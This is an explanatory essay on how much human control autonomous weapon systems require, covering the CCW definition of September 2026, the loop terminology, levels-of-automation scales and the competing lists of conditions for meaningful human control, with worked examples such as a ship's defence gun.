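# How much human control an autonomous weapon needs, and whether a person can supervise one through its interface

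## Autonomous weapons, their operators and the interface between them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. Navies have had simple versions since about 1980, mostly for shooting at incoming missiles and aircraft in places with few civilians. Machine learning and better sensors are now extending such weapons to more kinds of targets and places, and governments, lawyers and engineers disagree about how much a person must still do. The disagreement is partly legal and moral, but it is also practical, because the operator has to carry out any task the rules leave to a person through a screen and a set of controls.

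The operator's task varies widely. A target-recommendation system is software that proposes targets to people who decide whether to attack them. An officer in a headquarters might use one to approve strikes one at a time, with no strike going ahead until the officer agrees. The US Department of Defense is adopting the Maven Smart System, which links operators to sensor feeds and algorithms, according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026). In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari describes Israel's Habsora, which reportedly cross-references phone, imagery and location data before it generates an alert.

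Ship and base defences are guns or missile launchers, linked to sensors, that shoot down incoming missiles, aircraft or drones. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, which more than twenty other states have adopted, searches for targets, fires and checks for a kill with no operator input during the engagement, as Sari notes. The sailor at the console is there to notice a mistake and stop it. JURIST reports that in July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, a land-based system that tracks drones and automatically aims firearms at them.

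A crew may launch a drone towards enemy lines and then lose contact with it. The drone may be a loitering munition, which flies over an area until its sensors find a target and destroys itself in the attack. It may also be part of a swarm, a group of drones that attack together. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years earlier. This was probably the first time that autonomous drones had killed anyone. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI identified the targets: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

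In the usual shorthand, the officer is in the loop, the sailor is on the loop and the drone crew is out of the loop. An armed force could say that all of them exercise human control, but whether that is true depends on what each can see and can still change.

### The steps of an attack

Military doctrine divides an attack into steps in several ways, but these six cover it: find an object, identify it, select it from the candidates, decide to attack it, engage it and assess the result.

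Finding means picking an object out of sensor or intelligence data. Machines do this well because they can go through far more video and imagery than analysts can. Identifying is harder to define, and Sari counts at least five meanings of the word in the diplomats' debates, from noticing an object against its background to judging that it is legally a military objective. The main meaning lies between those two. A machine compares its sensor data with a target profile, which is a stored description such as the signal of a certain radar or the features of a certain vehicle. A match shows that the object resembles the profile, but not that it is a lawful target.

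In a planned NATO operation, selecting a target involves a series of decisions, which Sari describes. Political authorities first approve the sets of targets that planners may consider. Staff put an object on a candidate list, check the intelligence behind it and review whether an attack on it would be lawful and within the rules of engagement. The object then goes on a target list, a restricted list or a no-strike list. Commanders rank the validated targets and approve a final list, but the unit that fires must still confirm that the object in front of it is the one on the list. When a target appears without warning, people apply the same criteria faster and less formally. The last of these choices is the decision to attack, which commits the force to striking this object now. Engaging is the use of force, and assessing is finding out what the force did.

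According to Sari, machines now take some part at every stage, though no existing system runs the whole sequence. Judging the credibility of intelligence is among the harder tasks to automate. A weapon already in flight usually handles only the last part of the sequence, using a target profile that people wrote earlier. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, searches an area for radar emissions, compares them with a library of hostile signals and attacks any match without human approval. As an example of greater autonomy, writers most often cite the Turkish-made Kargu-2, which a UN panel described as having a "fire, forget and find" capability in Libya in 2020. Sari argues that the panel's account does not establish that the munition developed and validated its targets on board. He attributes the present limit on autonomy to on-board computing power and network links, so this limit could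 change.

The division of labour in three of these systems looks roughly like this:

| Step | Officer approving recommended strikes | Sailor at a Phalanx console | Crew that has launched a Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Machine, with analysts | Machine | Machine |
| Identify | Machine proposes, people check | Machine | Machine, from a library of radar signals |
| Select | Machine may rank, people choose | Machine | Machine, within an area and category that people set |
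| Decide | Person | Machine, unless the sailor stops it | Machine; people decided only to launch |
| Engage | A separate weapon, on a person's order | Machine | Machine |
| Assess | People, with machine help | Machine | People, afterwards and by other means |

The word "person" in the officer's column needs careful interpretation. Sari observes that automation sometimes leaves the human free to decide and sometimes limits them to confirming what the machine has produced.

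### The definition of September 2026

States discuss these weapons in Geneva in the Group of Governmental Experts, which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a report by consensus. Paragraph 25 of the report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons joined with other technology and "operating together". The system must be "capable of" identifying a target, selecting it and engaging it with fatal results, all "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

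The definition depends heavily on the word "capable". Shortly before the adoption, the group's chair read out the understandings behind the paragraph, which are recorded in a United Nations transcript. Under those understandings, "capable" applies to everything that follows it, and neither a system's intended purpose nor its primary function matters. On that reading, a weapon with a fully automatic mode counts even when its crew fires it by hand. A system with the lethal capability also meets the definition when its users employ it only to damage objects.

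The phrase "operating together" is new, and Sari raises concerns about it in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* on EJIL: Talk! (2026). Earlier drafts referred to functionally integrated components, which he reads as covering only the parts that the weapon needed in order to work. A military weather station may send useful data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so on this reading the station was not part of the weapon system. The chair maintained that the new phrase means the same thing. Sari doubts this because, in a network of sensors, analysis software and launchers, the parts that combine to strike a target may change from one attack to the next, and a part might count merely because it could contribute. If the system is a shifting network, supervision is also affected, because it becomes harder to say who "operates" it.

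Target-recommendation systems seem to fall outside the definition because they don't engage targets themselves. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, read an earlier draft of the characterization that way. The officer approving strikes is therefore probably not operating an autonomous weapon in the Geneva sense, although the looser wording on networks makes this less certain than it was. Either way, the officer has much the same problem of checking a machine's output.

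### What "without intervention" excludes

The phrase must allow for some human contribution, because somebody wrote the target profile, chose the area and pressed the launch button. Sari concludes from this that neither identification nor selection is fully automatic, even in a truly autonomous weapon. The American definition allows for the launch by saying that the weapon works without "further" intervention once activated. The Geneva text allows for the target profile in a sub-paragraph, under which a weapon remains autonomous if people have only described a set of possible targets, but not if they have picked the specific target or specific group of targets themselves.

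In the debate of 1 September, which the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcribes, Norway's delegate gave examples of what counts as a specific target or group. An enemy vehicle with a known licence plate is a specific target. A convoy of tanks moving down a particular road is a specific group because its members share a place and time, even though nobody has singled out each tank. Norway did not count three named combatants in different parts of the battlefield as a specific group, nor "enemy vehicles". The chair's closing statement similarly placed a weapon outside the definition if the attackers have identified the formation it will attack, but not if the machine finds its own targets within a category.

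Delegations also disagreed about timing. A person may choose a convoy as the target at noon, and the weapon may reach it at two, when the road has filled with other traffic. Norway, Britain and others therefore wanted the exclusion to apply only if people had also settled the circumstances of the engagement. Israel objected that the critical judgment is the choice of target, which a human has already made. Singapore pointed out that nobody can determine the circumstances of an attack in advance, only anticipate them. China was concerned about mines and similar devices, whose users never know when they will explode, so a test based on timing would cover weapons that nobody calls autonomous. Israel is right about who chose the target, but supervision depends on whether anyone can still act on a change in circumstances, and the condition that Norway's side proposed better reflects that.

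Another concern is that giving a human a token role in one function might take a whole system out of the definition, which covers only weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without intervention. Critics give the example of an operator who rubber-stamps every target the machine proposes. Sari accepts this concern. He proposes reading "select" broadly, so that it includes identification, and then asking which tasks people perform before activation and which they hand to the machine.

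This seems a better test than counting verbs, but it does not specify how much thought an approval must involve. The December 2025 draft in the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) referred to intervention by an operator "in the execution of these tasks". The final, adopted version drops those words and refers to a human being operating the system. Neither version sets a minimum, so on a literal reading a single click could be an intervention.

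### What an interface shows, and what it lets an operator do

A human-machine interface is the set of displays, controls and alerts through which an operator learns what a weapon is doing and directs or stops it. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how information passes in both directions. For example, an operator might enter a target's coordinates, and the system might return coordinates of its own with an estimate of collateral damage. The display shows the weapon's state and, if the operator is far away, its surroundings, which the operator may have no other way to see. The controls let the operator adjust settings, switch functions off or take over by hand.

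Puscas takes from engineering research three properties that make such control possible. Observability means that the operator can follow the system's status, predictability means that the operator understands how it behaves, and directability means that the operator can influence it. The sailor at the missile-defence console needs all three within seconds. The officer approving strikes also needs to see the evidence behind each recommendation. The crew whose drone has lost contact can no longer observe or direct it. They can only predict what it will do from what they knew before launch, so their interface was in effect a planning tool.

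Engineers call the sailor's kind of work supervisory control. A computer runs a process continuously, while a person sets its goals, monitors it and intervenes. The arrangement is common outside war. It changes the operator's skill from aiming the gun to judging whether a machine is aiming it at the right thing.

A person who controls the decision to fire can still make the wrong one. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter jet. Puscas attributes the mistake to the badly designed interface of the ship's Aegis combat system, whose overcomplicated display made the controllers think the airliner was descending towards them. Puscas also blames overconfidence in Aegis, because nobody challenged what the system appeared to show.

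### Three duties in the law of armed conflict

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, imposes three duties on attackers. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids attacks that they expect to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precaution requires them to take feasible steps to spare civilians, including verifying the target beforehand and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

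Autonomous weapons cause the most trouble when targets have to be verified. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, the people who plan an attack or decide to launch it must do "everything feasible" to check that each target is a military objective. Sari argues that they must verify the particular person or object to be attacked, and that a judgment about a category is not enough. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish whether the object in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry. Courts have reasoned in the same way. When a commander stood trial for the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, the judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none.

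Proportionality depends on the same check, because nobody can weigh civilian harm against the value of a target without knowing what the target is. Sari concludes that if a weapon finds its own targets after launch, the people who launch it cannot have completed the verification beforehand. He contrasts this with the view of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that the operator must complete the verification before launch and that people may never delegate legal assessments to a machine. In a working paper of August 2026, ICRC (2026) singled out the draft Geneva report's prohibition on using autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. The two views lead to quite different weapons, because the ICRC would allow a launch only where people already know enough about what the weapon will strike, while on Sari's view some of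 the checking happens after launch. Either a person does that checking through an interface that still works, or the machine does it alone.

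## How the degree of human involvement is classified

The loop is the cycle in which a system senses something, decides what to do about it and acts. The labels "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" depend on what happens if the person does nothing. When a person is in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until that person approves. When a person is on the loop, they watch the weapon, which attacks by itself unless they stop it. When people are out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop the attack once the weapon is running.

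A simplified example is a ship's defence gun with three modes. In manual mode, the radar shows objects on a screen, and the sailor decides which is a threat, aims and fires. In approval mode, the computer picks out the threat and aims, but the sailor must press a button to fire. In automatic mode, the computer also fires, and the sailor can only stop it with a switch. The sailor is in the loop in the manual and approval modes and on the loop in automatic mode. If a missile comes in too fast for anyone to reach the switch, the sailor is out of the loop for that attack, although nothing on the console has changed.

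Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, define the labels in much the same way. They consider a person in the loop if the machine performs a function for a while, then stops and waits for human input. They counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that have a supervised automatic mode, and Horowitz (2016) gives close-in guns as an example of such a system.

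Other writers use the labels slightly differently, which changes how the gun is classified. According to Popular Science's *Think Tank Publishes Report On Tanks That Think*, a person on the loop can stop a weapon's future firing. By that definition, a sailor who can prevent the second burst but not the first is still on the loop. A British training card made with the defence laboratory Dstl, *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, applies "in the loop" only to systems that need human input at every stage. This excludes the gun in approval mode, because its computer finds and selects the target unaided. The card also describes people as over the loop if they have strategic oversight but little detailed control, beside the loop if they work in partnership with the machine, and after the loop if they review what it did.

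### Ten levels and four stages

Engineers had a finer scale long before the debate on autonomous weapons. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published it in 1978, in a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles. Most writers now use the version in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, which appeared in 2000. In paraphrase, its levels are:

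1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and acts.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts, and tells the person if asked.
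9. The computer acts, and tells the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

The scale measures different things at different levels. Up to level 4, the levels differ in how far the computer narrows the person's options. Levels 5 and 6 differ in whose action is needed for anything to happen. From level 7 upwards, the levels differ in what the person finds out. This information comes too late to help anyone who has just been hit, but it can affect the next attack, because a sailor who knows that the gun has fired at the wrong aircraft can still switch it off.

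The scale also gives a single number to a whole system, which may be highly automated in some respects and hardly at all in others. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Each stage can range from fully manual to fully automatic. In an attack, finding a target is acquisition, identifying it is analysis, selecting it and deciding to attack are part of decision selection, and engaging it is action. A target-recommendation system might be almost fully automatic in the first two stages, partly automatic in the third and manual in the fourth. The officer using it makes the decision, but relies on information that the machine has gathered and analysed.

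### Sharkey's five levels for weapons

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, adapted this engineering work to weapons. His scale has only five levels, and he gives a verdict on each. The levels measure human supervisory control instead of machine autonomy, which is meant to make it clearer who commands and who is responsible (Sharkey 2016, *Staying in the loop*). The table below paraphrases the 2018 version, from his *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*.

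| Level | Division of work | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | The ideal | The person understands the situation, has time to think and can abort |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses | Could be acceptable | The person must really deliberate over the list |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve | Unacceptable | People tend to accept the machine's answer |
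| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | Unacceptable | There is no room for doubt, and the attack goes ahead by default |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks without human involvement | Unacceptable | The machine controls both critical functions |

The argument about defaults at level 4 is legal as well as psychological. International humanitarian law contains presumptions that protect civilians, and Sharkey thinks a system that attacks unless somebody objects undermines those presumptions.

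Sharkey's verdict on level 3 has varied. In February 2014, Sharkey and Brehm's *Losing control of our humanity* judged it "unacceptable" because operators come to accept computer-generated solutions and don't look for contrary information. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2014), the report of an expert meeting the ICRC held in Geneva the next month, contains a milder version of the scale, in which level 3 "could be acceptable" given adequate time for deliberation. The 2018 guideline again calls it "unacceptable". It repeats the reason from February 2014 almost word for word and also cites an experiment on an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles, in which operators at this level became less accurate when the computer's recommendations were wrong.

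All three texts describe level 3 the same way, but they disagree about whether more time would solve the problem. In the milder version the danger is hasty approval, while in the other two it is the arrangement itself, because a person who receives a single answer is inclined to accept it. The milder version seems more consistent with the rest of the scale. At level 2, the 2018 guideline warns that people may just take the top target on a ranked list, but it allows that enough time and attention could prevent this. It isn't obvious, then, why time and attention could never be enough at level 3, unless choosing from a list makes people think in a way that approving one target does not. That is possible, but the guideline doesn't argue for it.

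### Separate dimensions and a difference in kind

Scharre and Horowitz abandon levels because different writers' levels rarely match. They argue that "autonomy" refers to three independent things: the relationship between human and machine, which the loop labels describe; the machine's complexity; and the task the machine performs. Complexity runs from "automatic" devices such as toasters, through "automated" systems that follow more elaborate rules, to "autonomous" ones that learn or direct themselves. They admit that no clear boundaries separate these three categories.

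They compare a mine with a toaster. Both work by simple mechanical switches and leave people out of the loop once they are running, but the risks are very different because the tasks are. For the same reason, they consider it meaningless to call a weapon autonomous without saying which of its functions is autonomous. They add that some functions in an attack matter more to human control than others.

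Keeping complexity separate also avoids the common mistake of assuming that a more complex machine is under less human control. If a navy replaced the rules in its ship's gun with a neural network, the machine would be more complex, but in approval mode the gun would still fire only after the sailor pressed the button. The sailor might find the new software harder to predict, which could be a good reason to demand more human control, but the change of software would not itself reduce the control the sailor already had.

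Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose replacing the spatial metaphor of the loop with a causal test for AI systems in general. Human involvement is constitutive, which they equate with "in the loop", if the process cannot produce a decision without the person's contribution. It is corrective, or "on the loop", if the process produces a decision by default but the person can prevent, change or override it. They compare the constitutive person to a gate and the corrective one to a switch.

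On the ten-level scale, the computer needs a person's approval to act at level 5, while at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action. Baum and Laux point out that the scale counts this as one more step, although the person's role changes in kind. If the operator is distracted, the attack is held up at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

Baum and Laux also sort corrective involvement by its timing. Synchronous involvement means the person can intervene before a particular decision takes effect, as a sailor with a working stop switch can. Asynchronous involvement comes too late to change that decision but can improve later ones, for example when an officer reviews the week's engagements and adjusts the settings. Anticipatory involvement sets limits in advance, such as the speeds and directions of approach that the gun may treat as threats. They count it as corrective, rather than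 just design, only if people can revise those limits in light of how the system behaves.

Their paper also draws a distinction based on how the person thinks, which applies whether the person is the gate or the switch. They ask whether the person could have reached the same judgment by independent means. A sailor who can see the approaching aircraft through binoculars has some check on the computer, but one who sees it only as a symbol drawn by the gun's own software has very little.

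### The ship's gun on every scale

The table shows where each classification puts the three modes of the gun.

| Classification | Manual mode | Approval mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop labels | In | In | On, or out if the sailor cannot react in time |
| Sheridan and Verplank's level | 1 | 5 | 6 if the gun waits for a veto, 7 if it fires and then reports |
| Parasuraman and colleagues' stages | Acquisition largely automatic, the rest manual | Acquisition and analysis automatic, decision shared, action automatic after approval | All four automatic |
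| Sharkey's level | 1, if there is time to deliberate | 3 | 4, or 5 if no veto is possible |
| Scharre and Horowitz: tasks given to the machine | Detecting | Detecting, selecting and aiming | Detecting, selecting, aiming and firing |
| Scharre and Horowitz: complexity | Rule-based | Rule-based | Rule-based |
| Baum and Laux's causal role | Constitutive | Constitutive | Corrective |

The classifications differ most on approval mode. The loop labels and the causal test group it with manual mode, because in both the gun does not fire until the sailor acts. But approval mode fails Sharkey's guideline, as automatic mode does. This is because the loop labels are based on who can block an attack, while Sharkey's levels are partly a prediction of how well that person will think. His level 1 includes mental conditions, among them full awareness of the target area and "active cognitive participation".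 A sailor who fires by hand in a panic may therefore not qualify for level 1, although every other classification in the table would treat the gun as being under manual control.

In automatic mode the gun fires and then reports, which is level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Sharkey's scale has no matching level, because it has nothing between a human veto and no human involvement. In Baum and Laux's terms, the sailor has no synchronous control over the first shot but may have it over the next, and so might save a second aircraft. None of the scales records how long the veto lasts, so a gun that waits two seconds and one that waits two minutes are both at level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

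Sharkey's verdict on automatic mode is also less firm than the table in his guideline suggests. According to a footnote to the milder 2014 version, in *Autonomous weapon systems*, Phalanx and similar defences against missiles and mortar shells may be acceptable against military objects. The footnote's reasons are that they repeat a small set of actions in uncluttered places with a very low risk to civilians, and that people monitor them constantly and can shut them down quickly. Yet the scale on the same pages rejects levels 4 and 5 as posing "unacceptable risks of mishap". A month earlier, Sharkey and Brehm had written that such systems finish their work within seconds, so operators can do little more than switch them on and off. If that is right, the case for accepting these systems must rest mainly on their targets and where they are used, which the scale does not measure.

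### A homing missile, and which loop is meant

The British training card uses an air-to-air missile to show that the phrase "in the loop" is ambiguous. A pilot finds an aircraft on radar, establishes that it is hostile and releases an AMRAAM, a medium-range missile that entered service in 1991. The missile flies to a set volume of space, turns on its own radar, detects the target and calculates how to intercept it. The pilot is in the loop if the term refers to the decision to launch, but not if it refers to the missile's guidance.

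Under most definitions, the classification depends on who chose the target. In the definitions reprinted in the Center for the Study of the Drone's *Autonomous Weapons at the UN* (2015), a weapon is semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that a human has chosen. The missile qualifies, and the Geneva definition would probably exclude it for a similar reason. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) go further in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, arguing that a pilot who fires beyond visual range has meaningful control even though everything the pilot knows about the target comes from sensors and computers.

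Sharkey's levels do not fit the missile well. Level 5 is wrong because the pilot selected the target. Level 1 requires the ability to notice changes in the target area and abort quickly, which the pilot may lose once the missile is guiding itself. The missile also has to find the target again with its own radar, and another aircraft could conceivably have entered that airspace in the meantime. A single label covers two different kinds of control, choosing the target and ensuring that the weapon hits it.

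The card concludes that any claim about a person in the loop is ambiguous until somebody specifies which loop. This is correct, but it is a reason to specify the loop rather than drop the phrase. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review, which the card quotes, promises a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing the President's decisions to start and stop using nuclear weapons, so the decisions it covers are clear.

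Baum and Laux build the same requirement into their definitions, which always refer to a person's role in a particular process. In their example of a car, the driver is a gate for lane changes, which need the driver's confirmation, and a switch for the route, which the car chooses unless the driver overrides it. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to intervene, so the driver can at most adjust its sensitivity beforehand. The question of whether the car as a whole has a human in the loop therefore has no useful answer, and the same is true of a warship with several weapons and several modes for each.

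### The supervisor who never acts

If a ship's gun spends a month in automatic mode and the sailor on watch never touches the stop switch, the sailor may have checked every engagement and found nothing wrong, or may have been asleep. The gun's firing record and its classification by degree of human involvement would be the same in both cases.

Baum and Laux argue that if the system requires a person's sign-off, that person is a gate, however routine the sign-off has become. If it requires none, a person who watches without intervening makes no causal difference to any particular shot. They still consider such watching useful, because an attentive supervisor changes what would have happened if a shot had been wrong. Their definitions of the two roles do not cover this, so they separately define a "human overseer" as someone who is systematically prepared and in a position to monitor the system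 consciously and intervene, in order to substantially reduce the risks from AI.

The counterpart in approval mode is an operator who presses the button every time. This operator's involvement is constitutive, because the gun would not fire without it, but the operator contributes no judgment. Sharkey and Brehm made a similar complaint about governments' promises to keep a human in the loop, which might mean only that someone presses a button to start an attack or programs a weapon for a mission.

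Being in the loop is therefore not always better than being on it. Baum and Laux think that an attentive supervisor with a real ability to intervene may give more protection than someone who approves everything. Still, requiring approval has an advantage that doesn't depend on anyone's diligence, because the gun doesn't fire if the sailor in approval mode falls asleep. That is safer if the approaching object is an airliner, but not if it is a missile about to hit the ship.

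### Weapons that change level, and the case against ranking

A weapon's level of human involvement can change during use. A captain might keep a ship's gun in approval mode while passing through a busy strait, then switch it to automatic when several missiles approach at once. The level can also change without anyone choosing it. An operator watching an autonomous drone is on the loop until jamming cuts the radio link, and is then out of the loop. Caton, writing for the US Army's Strategic Studies Institute, therefore argues that policy should treat autonomy as a function that varies rather than a fixed property of a system.

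This is one of several objections in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by a Defense Science Board task force for the US Department of Defense. The task force reviewed many studies of "levels of autonomy" that the department had funded, and recommended that the department abandon the idea. It argued that a mission consists of many functions that run one after another or at the same time, and that each may be divided differently between person and computer. A system can therefore be at more than one level at once. In the gun's manual mode, for instance, the radar searches automatically but the sailor fires.

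The task force also thought that military planners had misunderstood Sheridan's levels. He meant them as a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment, but planners treated them as a roadmap in which each level was a harder engineering goal than the last. Developers then concentrated on adding functions to the machine and neglected the interfaces that would let operators confirm what it was doing. The task force believed this led to brittle designs that needed extra staff whenever something unexpected happened.

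It proposed examining each design from three viewpoints instead of using levels. Designers would consider how autonomy affects people at different ranks, from the vehicle operator to the mission commander, and how the division of work changes during a mission. They would also consider what the whole system loses with each improvement. For example, software that performs best in the expected situation may perform worse in an unexpected one.

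The argument against using levels as roadmaps for designing systems is persuasive, but it is weaker against using them to describe systems. The task force had been asked to find ways for the military to use autonomy more aggressively, and one of its complaints was that levels add to fears of uncontrolled machines. To calm those fears, it said that people supervise all autonomous systems to some degree. That is hard to reconcile with a drone that attacks after its crew has lost contact, unless writing the software and launching the drone count as supervision. A scale with a category for weapons that nobody can stop at least identifies such a case.

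Some engineers also still defend levels of automation. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defends the four-stage model he helped write. He argues that simplifying some parts of it and elaborating others can address some of the doubts that another researcher, Kaber, raised about its usefulness in design.

### What the scales are still good for

The scales work best when they describe one function at a particular time. For example, an inspector could check the claim that "the gun selects targets automatically and fires only on approval while the ship is in the strait", which also means that the gun will not fire if the sailor does nothing. The distinction between approval and veto is probably the most useful one to preserve, because it describes how the machine works and doesn't require guessing at the operator's state of mind.

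*What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2019) slightly rewords Sharkey's five levels and replaces his fixed verdicts on them with a default and exceptions. By default, a person must choose the target, as at levels 1 and 2. States could agree to exceptions as "if-then" rules, which depend on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it behaves. Level 3 might be enough for targets that people have already identified and mapped in planning, or for targets that appear unexpectedly in a structured setting, provided that a person confirms no civilians are there. Level 4 might be enough for defending ships, bases or vehicles with people in them, which covers Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome and the German gun system MANTIS. Level 5 is never acceptable. Loitering, learning and working in a swarm each count in favour of more human control.

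This handles the ship's gun better than a verdict on each level can, because it takes account of the target and the surroundings. But it leaves out an important part of Sharkey's wording. His level 4 gives the person "restricted time to veto", and he objected to it in large part because the time was short. In Amoroso and Tamburrini's version, the supervisor "retains the power to override its choices and abort the attack", with no mention of time. If a gun completes an engagement in seconds, the supervisor may not have time to use that power. The exception for such guns might still be justified because they shoot at missiles in places with few civilians, but not because a supervisor is present.

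## What makes a person's supervision more than nominal

A person who sits at a console and presses "fire" whenever a computer signals a target is in the loop. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for the Geneva talks, Roff and Moyes (2016) deny that this is human control in any substantive sense, because the person acts "without cognitive clarity or awareness". The easiest way to see what is missing is to improve the person's position one step at a time.

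The person first needs information. The signal shows only that the computer has found something, not what the object is, why the computer picked it, who is nearby, or what the weapon would do there.

Data on a screen is of little help to an operator who doesn't understand the weapon. If the software tends to mistake lorries for rocket launchers in heavy rain, an operator who doesn't know this will trust its identifications as much in rain as in sunshine.

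The person also needs time to deliberate. Sharkey distinguishes fast, automatic reasoning from slow deliberation, which stress and hurry easily disrupt. Someone reasoning automatically treats the evidence at hand as complete. In Sharkey's example, a man firing a rifle looks like a fighter, but a quick look around might show that he is shooting at a wolf to protect his goats.

An operator who spots a mistake needs a working way to intervene. If the weapon needs approval to attack, the operator can withhold that approval. After a launch, or with a weapon that attacks unless stopped, the operator needs a control that still reaches the weapon.

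Finally, the person needs authority to refuse. Horowitz and Scharre describe a version of the case, taken from the philosopher Peter Asaro, in which someone must press a button every time a light bulb comes on. Information and time would not improve that person's control, because the instruction does not allow them to act on a doubt. In practice, the same is true of an operator who is formally free to refuse but whose superiors punish every missed target.

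### The origin of the phrase, and four lists

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group. Its *Killer Robots* (2013) compared two official British positions. A minister had just told the House of Lords that weapons "will always be under human control". But in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire on its own sensor data without asking anyone, and considered this legal if the control system assessed the legal principles properly. Both positions could be true if "human control" meant very little. Somebody always sets some parameters of a mission, and Article 36 argued that this alone was clearly not enough.

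The table compares its conditions with three later lists.

| Condition | Article 36, 2013 | Horowitz and Scharre, 2015 | Roff and Moyes, 2016 | Sharkey, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | "Adequate", on the target area, the reason for the suggestion, the mission and the effects | Enough to ensure that the attack is lawful | Accurate, on the aim, the technology and the context | "Full" awareness of the target area when starting the attack |
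| Understanding of the weapon | Not listed separately | Testing, design and training that ensure effective control | Predictable, reliable and transparent technology that the user understands | Not listed separately |
| Time | Not listed | No minimum | The person acts while the information is still relevant | Enough to deliberate on the target and the likely effects |
| Means to intervene after launch | Not listed | Rejected as a general requirement | Required, but another system or process may do it | Required, and it must be rapid |
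| Accountability | A condition | A result of informed, conscious decisions | A condition | Not listed |
| Authority to refuse | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

Three of the differences go beyond wording. One is how much the person must know. A 2014 statement by Sharkey's committee had demanded "full" awareness. Horowitz and Scharre reject that standard because soldiers have almost never met it, and prefer Article 36's "adequate", which they take to mean enough to judge whether the attack is lawful. They also allow one person to choose the target and another to release the weapon, each answering for their own part.

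The lists also differ on what must remain possible after launch, and this difference matters most for supervision. Sharkey requires that the operator be able to notice when a target is no longer legitimate and call off the attack. Article 36's original list would allow a well-informed person to launch a weapon at one target and walk away. Roff and Moyes want a capacity for timely intervention, but they allow for systems faster than people and say that "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days. A timer that makes a drone destroy itself might therefore be enough for them, though not for Sharkey.

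The third disagreement is about how much one human decision may cover. Article 36 accepts that a single attack may have several targets, but thinks control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out several attacks that each need separate consideration. Roff and Moyes similarly want a person to order each attack, at the lowest level where someone must make a legal judgment, so a general's orders for a whole campaign would not be enough. They admit that nobody has settled how far apart the targets of one attack may be in distance or time. Horowitz and Scharre leave open whether control must apply to individual attacks.

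None of the four lists includes the authority to refuse, although most seem to presuppose it. Article 36 comes closest, arguing in a footnote that choosing to comply with the law has value only if the person is free to choose otherwise.

### Whether "meaningful" is too vague

Because these lists differ so much, some may complain that the phrase "meaningful human control" has no fixed content. Horowitz and Scharre warned that it could become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that would seem to resolve the problem but only move the argument to what counts as meaningful. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, had noted a related difficulty in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* (2014). People were dropping Article 36's words "over individual attacks", so some might mean control over weapon systems and others control over certain functions.

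Roff and Moyes reply that "meaningful" was always a placeholder. They see it as a signal that negotiators have to work out what kind of control is necessary, and they consider where to draw the line a political choice. *Filling the Empty Box*, published by the European Society of International Law, adds that the concept lets states avoid the intractable dispute over where automation ends and autonomy begins. States can instead ask how much control people should have over any weapon.

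Others have tried to specify what meaningful human control requires. Amoroso and Tamburrini concede in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that even its supporters disagree about this, and they derive more precise requirements from ethical and legal concerns. Cook proposes in *Taming Killer Robots* that each weapon be judged on time, geography and discernment.

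Defending "meaningful" as a placeholder works at the start of a negotiation but not in a finished rule, because an inspector can't apply a placeholder. The law of armed conflict already depends on vague words, and as Article 36 points out, nobody can say exactly where civilian harm becomes "excessive". But the proportionality rule at least specifies what to weigh against what, which "meaningful" doesn't do until somebody adds a list of criteria.

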